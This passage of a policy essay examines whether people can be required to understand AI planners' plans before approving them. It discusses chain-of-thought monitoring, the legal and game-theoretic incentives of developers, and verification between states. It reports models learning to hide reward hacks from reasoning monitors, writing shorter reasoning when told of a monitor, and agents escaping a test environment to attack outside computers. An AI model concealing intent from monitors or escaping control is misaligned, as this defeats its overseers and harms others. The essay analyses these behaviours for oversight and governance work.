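A rule might instead require developers to train planners to reason in a way people can read and approve of. Google found by accident how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and separate from any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

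During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, so a person reading it might have thought the problem was going away. But features of the model's solutions that correlate with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning is the likely cause, although this is only one pair of runs.

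Suppose, for example, that the city's planner can exploit a bug in the simulator, and its developers subtract 0.7 from its reward whenever its reasoning mentions the bug.

| What the planner does | Simulator's score | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a real solution | 0.6 on average | 0 | 0.6 |
| Exploits the bug and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Exploits the bug and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

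Training reinforces whatever behavior gets the most reward, which here is exploiting the bug without mentioning it. A bonus for clear reasoning has the same weakness, because a grader can tell whether a text is clear but not whether it describes how the model arrived at the plan.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, found that lightly penalising bad reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved, but that penalising it too much taught them to hide their intent while they kept hacking. It therefore suggested leaving the chain of thought alone, even if that means losing some performance. This loss is one form of the monitorability tax.

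*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a chain of thought can become misleading even if developers grade only the final output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

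Developers may be able to reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output, rather than for how it looks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes this method, which improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The city would still have to check that its engineers could use such reasoning.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

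A rule about written reasoning cannot cover what a model works out without writing it down. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares a chain of thought to the notes people make while solving a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there. It needs fewer notes if it can do more in one step.

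Models are getting better at working without a chain of thought as a side effect of getting better in general. Developers first train a base model to predict text and measure its success by its perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can reliably do more without a chain of thought.

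OpenAI's researchers also conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture make models better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers base their conclusion on these two abilities, which are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, also finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

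Some architectures are designed to do more of their reasoning internally. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra used "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its work through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This saves computing, but less of the reasoning appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth, the amount of computation it can do in one step, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Critics worried more about the precedent. Several safety experts told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that other companies might copy the method and take it further, until nobody could read what their models were thinking.

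This would weaken the comprehension requirement less than it would weaken a rule about reasoning, because the requirement applies to the plan and not to how the planner found it. But the engineers would lose a source of explanations and an early warning if the planner were looking for something harmful.

### More plans than reviewers can read

Even honest reviewers can stop following the requirement if they have too much to read. Suppose the planner proposes 300 changes to the grid each month, and ten engineers have a total of 1,200 hours to review them. If it takes 40 hours to understand a change, they can approve 30 and must reject or postpone the other 270. If they instead divide their time equally among all 300, each change gets four hours, and they probably understand none of them. A faster planner would add more changes to the queue, but the engineers would have the same number of hours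 to review them.

People also pay less attention when problems are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. A good planner also makes problems rare, so an engineer who has approved 200 sound plans in a row doesn't expect the next to be dangerous.

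People can sign off without doing the review their signature is supposed to prove. US courts that handle foreclosures often require a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. In 2010 an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 such documents a month without checking their contents himself. That is roughly one per working minute, so anyone who counted the signatures could have known that nobody was reading the files. Similar practices at other companies led to a $25 billion settlement in 2012.

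Managers may also lower the standard openly. A queue of unapproved plans costs money every day, while the harm from approving a misunderstood one may never come. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers advised against flying because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals in its boosters. They couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and managers overruled them. One engineer later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. Under the comprehension requirement, a plan can't be approved until people understand it, but a city under pressure could easily reverse the burden of proof by asking its engineers to say exactly what is wrong with the relay table.

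### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on understanding AI systems, but its main provisions on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation postponing them came into force six days earlier. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists critical infrastructure among the uses with the earlier date. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies technical standards that turn the law into procedures.

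Article 14 requires that overseers can understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. This is mainly a rule about design, and a company can build a system that someone could oversee properly without showing that anyone does.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a company might be able to supply that without understanding why the system gave its answer. The right covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before the new dates. It also excludes critical infrastructure, so residents of a European city could not use it to ask why their street lost power.

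Europe's data protection law already goes further for some fully automated decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result, which resembles the counterfactual questions in a comprehension test.

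The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The reasons must be specific, so telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. The law makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't extract reasons from a model can't lawfully use it to refuse credit. But the official commentary on the rules lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived at their address too long or too briefly.

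The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the main reason. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely qualified, or with the average among all applicants:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely qualified | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of debt | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 40 |

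The applicant falls furthest short on credit history (by 15 points) under the first method and on debt (by 18 points) under the second. Both reasons are true, but an applicant who wants to know what to change could get either answer.

There is little direct evidence on whether these notices help applicants understand decisions, and the evidence on human oversight is discouraging. In 2022 Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. In Poland, clerks at job centres could overrule software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The software may often have been right, but clerks also had little time and feared having to justify a change, so it was easier to accept the software's choice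 than to use their legal power to overrule it.

### What an inspector can check

The city can enforce the requirement better by checking how its reviewers work than by setting standards for the planner's texts. It can record which version of a plan each engineer read, for how long, why she approved it and which commands the planner then sent. These records can disprove that an engineer understood a plan, as the GMAC signatures did, although they can't prove that she did. If a plan takes 40 hours to understand and an engineer approves three in one day, the records are enough to show that she didn't understand them all. Similarly, a developer's training records can show whether it rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its chain of thought.

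Outside auditors can pick approved plans at random and test whether the people who approved them understand them. Suppose engineers approve 360 plans a year and the auditors choose 20. If the engineers didn't understand 10% of the plans, the sample has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of those plans. If they didn't understand 2%, the chance is only about a third. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting that engineers often approve plans they don't understand than at catching a single dangerous approval. The most consequential plans each need a test before anyone carries them out.

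The penalty for failing an audit also has to outweigh the savings from skipping review. If a private grid company saves $4,000 in wages each time it skips a proper review, and auditors examine one plan in 18, the fine must exceed $72,000 per failed plan for skipping to lose money on average. It must be higher if unprepared reviewers sometimes pass the audit.

Companies shouldn't decide for themselves whether such a rule covers them. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a bias audit of it. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially helps make the decision, and employers judge that themselves.

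Limits on what a planner can do make the reviewers' workload manageable. Suppose 270 of the 300 monthly changes affect only districts that the city can disconnect, and hardware prevents the planner from touching anything else or from switching off homes with medical equipment. The engineers can study those limits once and let the 270 changes through, which leaves them 40 hours for each of the other 30. They also need to cap how many changes can be in place at once, because changes that are harmless individually may cause harm together.

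## Would rival developers and states accept it?

A government can fine a grid company for breaking the comprehension requirement, but the developers that supply AI planners compete in many countries at once, and nobody can fine a powerful state. Developers and states therefore have to decide whether to accept the requirement without knowing whether their rivals will.

### A game between two developers

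Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt a rule that their planners wait to act on a plan until reviewers understand it. Adopting the rule costs a developer *c*. Each developer that adopts it makes AI safer, which is worth *b*/2 to each of the two. If only one adopts it, the other takes business worth *s* from the adopter.

| Outcome | Payoff | If *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
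| Both adopt | *b* − *c* each | 3 each |
| Neither adopts | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one adopts: the adopter | *b*/2 − *c* − *s* | −1 |
| Only one adopts: the holdout | *b*/2 + *s* | 4 |

If *b* is greater than *c*, the developers do better when both adopt than when neither does. But whatever its rival does, a developer that adopts instead of holding out changes its own payoff by

*b*/2 − *c* − *s*

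which is −1 in this example. Both therefore hold out and get 0, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Reducing *c*, what a developer gives up by adopting the rule, might not solve the problem. If better explanations brought *c* to 0, each developer in the example would be indifferent between adopting the rule and not. If instead a holdout gained nothing from its rival's caution (*s* = 0), each would adopt the rule even if the other did not, and even with *c* at 1. In practice *c* and *s* are linked, because a holdout wins customers by offering the capability that the adopter gives up.

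Because of the optimizer's curse, the rule could also be a net benefit. In that case *c* is negative, and both developers in the example would adopt the rule. But customers see the high scores of a holdout's opaque plans, so the holdout could keep winning business until those plans disappointed them.

Developers also compete year after year. Suppose each follows the rule as long as the other does, and both abandon it for good once either cheats. A developer that cheats gets a payoff of 4 once and then nothing, while one that complies gets 3 every year, so complying is the better choice if next year's payoff is worth at least a quarter as much as this year's. If cheating takes three years to discover, next year's payoff has to be worth at least 63% as much. The threat of retaliation won't deter a developer that expects one year's lead to be decisive, because its rival would then have no chance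 to retaliate.

Adding developers makes acceptance harder. If six of them share the task of producing the same total safety benefit of 4, each developer's contribution is worth only 0.67 to that developer instead of 2.

### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

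Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *x*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *x* − *d*, and can then expect a payoff of about that much. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*x*. Overtaking pays whenever *ex* is greater than *d*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

*d* / *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

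As more teams compete, the best team's lead over the second-best shrinks. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, that lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. *Racing to the precipice* also reports, more surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

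A team in such a race might drop precautions, including the comprehension requirement. Real races are probably less dangerous than these numbers suggest, because several developers can profit at once, they can make agreements with each other, and some precautions also improve the product. But the model helps explain why a team with a small lead over a rival it hates has little reason to be patient.

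### Why agents might outcompete advisers

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because a person who has to approve each step costs money and slows the system down. A trading firm whose staff approved every order would lose to one whose software responded in a thousandth of a second.

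Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses its own experiments learns more than one that waits for data, and even deciding which part of a problem to think about next is a kind of action. A company that wants only advice may therefore get better advice from an agent.

The second argument is a weaker objection to the comprehension requirement than to Karnofsky's tools. The city's planner can freely try millions of settings in the simulator, as long as the engineers understand the plan it finally proposes. It loses only the ability to experiment on the real grid without approval.

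The force of the economic argument depends on how fast the work moves. A city that has to wait two years for new transformers loses little by spending a month on review, but a company defending its computers against an attack may have only minutes to respond. Competition is therefore likely to weaken the requirement first in trading and cyberdefence, and much later in construction.

### Promises to keep reasoning readable

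The leading developers' closest proposals would limit models or keep their reasoning readable, but none would restrict models to plans that people understand. In a joint paper in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought as valuable but fragile. They recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, has also published a brief on the subject. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants developers to disclose architectures that let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

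OpenAI's later conduct is a reason for doubt. Several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests had found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In one test, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write a disproportionately short chain of thought.

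OpenAI published this result itself, much as the joint paper recommended. It also promised not to accept a further decline beyond some limit, but Gizmodo notes that it didn't say how it would define that limit. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence rather than its architecture. If that is right, developers may have to hold back capability to keep their models monitorable.

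Developers do accept some sacrifices for safety, at least after a scare. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, the journalist Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That is substantial, but software does the monitoring, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait for people to understand its systems' plans.

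### Limits on models

In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki argued that no developer should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a commentary on the essay, summarises the remedy as voluntary slowdowns, coordination between developers and more alignment research.

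OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious developers from falling behind, and it describes its own pause in September as having "a real competitive cost". But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

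OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a base model predicts text better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own scores and acknowledged that they show competitors where the company stands. In the race model, that knowledge could increase the danger. Outside evaluators could avoid this by reporting only whether each developer had stayed within the limit.

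In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, it is easy to game, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That last effect would matter for comprehension because reinforcement learning can reward strategies nobody can explain.

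Such a cap could miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay at GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of the progress of those years by improving later stages of training. Scores are also hard to compare between developers because their models divide text into pieces differently.

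In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap would slow progress. The data cover 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on a combined index of benchmarks from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75% for the remaining speed.

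Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a cap made developers focus on other methods. Cheating could also be easy, because a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

Even a perfect cap on models could not replace the requirement that humans understand the plans. A program that only tunes relays doesn't predict text, so it has no perplexity to limit, yet engineers may still be unable to understand its table of settings. A model far more capable than the cap allows might also write a storm plan that every engineer understands. Limits on models are more useful against dangers that arise before anyone reviews a plan, such as agents escaping from a test.

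### Pacing and who should decide it

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers improve AI more slowly, without stopping. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants each developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others do. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

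Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and audits and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives outsiders some figures to follow, including how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. An evaluator inside Anthropic could also measure comprehension by asking researchers to explain the AI-written work they had approved, as in Bodkin and colleagues' audit.

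Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race, and a leader may find a slower race convenient. This is a good reason to want a law rather than a promise, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing developers, both welcomed the proposal.

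Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure the talks.

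An agreement among developers to sell only AI planners that wait until humans understand their plans could face a similar lawsuit, because customers would lose the option of a faster product. Citing safety would not automatically protect the agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price, although the society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. Developers would face less legal risk if each adopted the requirement independently, and the least if a law imposed it on all of them.

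### Liability, customers and fear

In the two-developer game, both developers would adopt the rule if holding out became worse by more than 1. Liability could do this. Suppose a holdout has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs 60. If courts make it pay in full, its expected bill is 1.2, so adopting is better. If it has only 30 to pay with, its expected bill is 0.6, so it holds out. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which can cost more than a company owns.

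Records of what reviewers understood could help a company show that it took reasonable care. But they could also hurt the company if reviewers recognised a danger and approved the plan anyway. A company's lawyers might prefer reviewers who know less, unless courts treat approving an opaque plan as negligence in itself.

Customers and employees can also change developers' incentives. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. He is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is plausible, because a developer whose engineers leave for a more careful rival loses people it can't easily replace.

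For plans like the city's, customers may matter even more, because the reviewers work for the customer. The city can write the comprehension requirement into its contract and let developers compete to offer the planner whose plans are best explained. It also runs the only grid in town, so residents won't switch to a faster competitor while the engineers study a plan. In the game's terms, *s* is close to 0, and the city would adopt the rule as long as its share of the added safety was worth more than what it gave up. A hospital or a water company, unlike a trading firm, is in much the same position.

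Shared fear increases *b*, the value developers put on safety. If *b* rose above 6 in the example, each developer would adopt the rule whatever its rival did. If only one developer became that worried, it would adopt the rule alone and its rival would still refuse. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators looks somewhat like this, although giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up every opaque plan.

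There is evidence that the fear is spreading. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for an international slowdown in automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, found some support for the signatories' claim that such research is close to full automation, but noted that the letter contains no specific justification for it. Fear can also speed up a race if each side is more afraid of the other winning than of an accident, so rivals would have to fear the same thing for it to slow them down.

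### What states have agreed to

States have fewer reasons than developers to restrain themselves, because courts can't make them pay damages and they have no customers to lose to a competitor. They may also believe that their survival depends on staying ahead. The agreements so far mostly cover things that governments or companies were already inclined to do.

The main agreement within the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. According to Amodei, it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants discussions of perplexity to contribute to the standards the accord calls for. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Testing whether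 staff understand the AI-written plans they approve would go beyond what the companies have promised.

Chinese officials also say people must stay in charge. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for systems that people can review, monitor and trace. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. These statements make an agreement easier to imagine, but they don't commit China to rejecting a plan just because nobody understands it.

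In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest thing to a rule about decisions, and it was easy to accept because neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But it falls well short of the comprehension requirement, since a president who ordered a strike because an AI system recommended it, without understanding why, would still have made the decision personally.

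A military could demand more understanding of slower decisions, such as where to build a base, but would find this much harder in combat. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 30 seconds to reach a ship that detects it 9 kilometres away. Navies therefore let automatic guns fire without waiting for approval, and officers have to understand the guns' rules beforehand. A state that replaced such rules with an opaque AI planner might gain an advantage that its rival felt forced to match.

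### Would an agreement with China help?

Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, has described several plans for different levels of political will. The most ambitious, "Plan A", assumes a strong international agreement that removes most of the pressure to race and slows AI down for perhaps ten years, while governments and developers invest heavily in safety. Plan A would restrict AI development rather than the plans people carry out, but it would make the comprehension requirement far easier to accept, because reviewers could take their time without a rival pulling ahead. In the game's terms, it would bring *s* close to 0.

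American proposals tend to combine cooperation with pressure. Amodei supports talks with China, including a new hotline for reporting incidents, but also wants to keep restricting AI chip exports. IFP recommends joint guidelines with China alongside tighter chip controls. In the race model, a larger lead gives the United States more room for precautions, but greater enmity reduces that room. If chip controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the United States would have no more room for precautions than before.

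Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules can't cover only one alliance if the risks are as large as Amodei believes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Including more states would give the rules more legitimacy, but more states would then have to comply.

### What could a rival state check?

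The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without trusting each other. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that technical tools could help countries do the same with AI. How well these tools could work depends on what a treaty limits.

| What the treaty limits | How a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Satellite images, electricity use, chip records, inspections | Hide or spread out the chips, or train more efficiently |
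| Model architecture | Inspect the code and test the model under supervision | Keep another model elsewhere |
| Monitorability | Run agreed tests on the model | Train the model to do well on those tests |
| Plans that reviewers don't understand | Read the plans and question the reviewers | Keep plans secret or coach the reviewers |

Computing power is the easiest to check because large data centres are hard to hide. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, to learn which methods work. But writing one plan takes far less computing power than training the planner, so checking a limit on training wouldn't reveal how a state used the planner afterwards.

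Checking an architecture requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors might be able to confirm a single fact, such as how much computation a model does before it writes each word, without taking a copy of the model. They would still need to know that the model they inspected was the one in use.

Human understanding of an AI's plans would be much harder to verify than warhead counts. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile, but they never had to check whether a general understood a war plan. To test whether the people reviewing an AI's plans for a foreign power grid understood them, inspectors would need to ask how the grid could fail. Good questions would also show how to sabotage the grid, so no government would let a rival write them.
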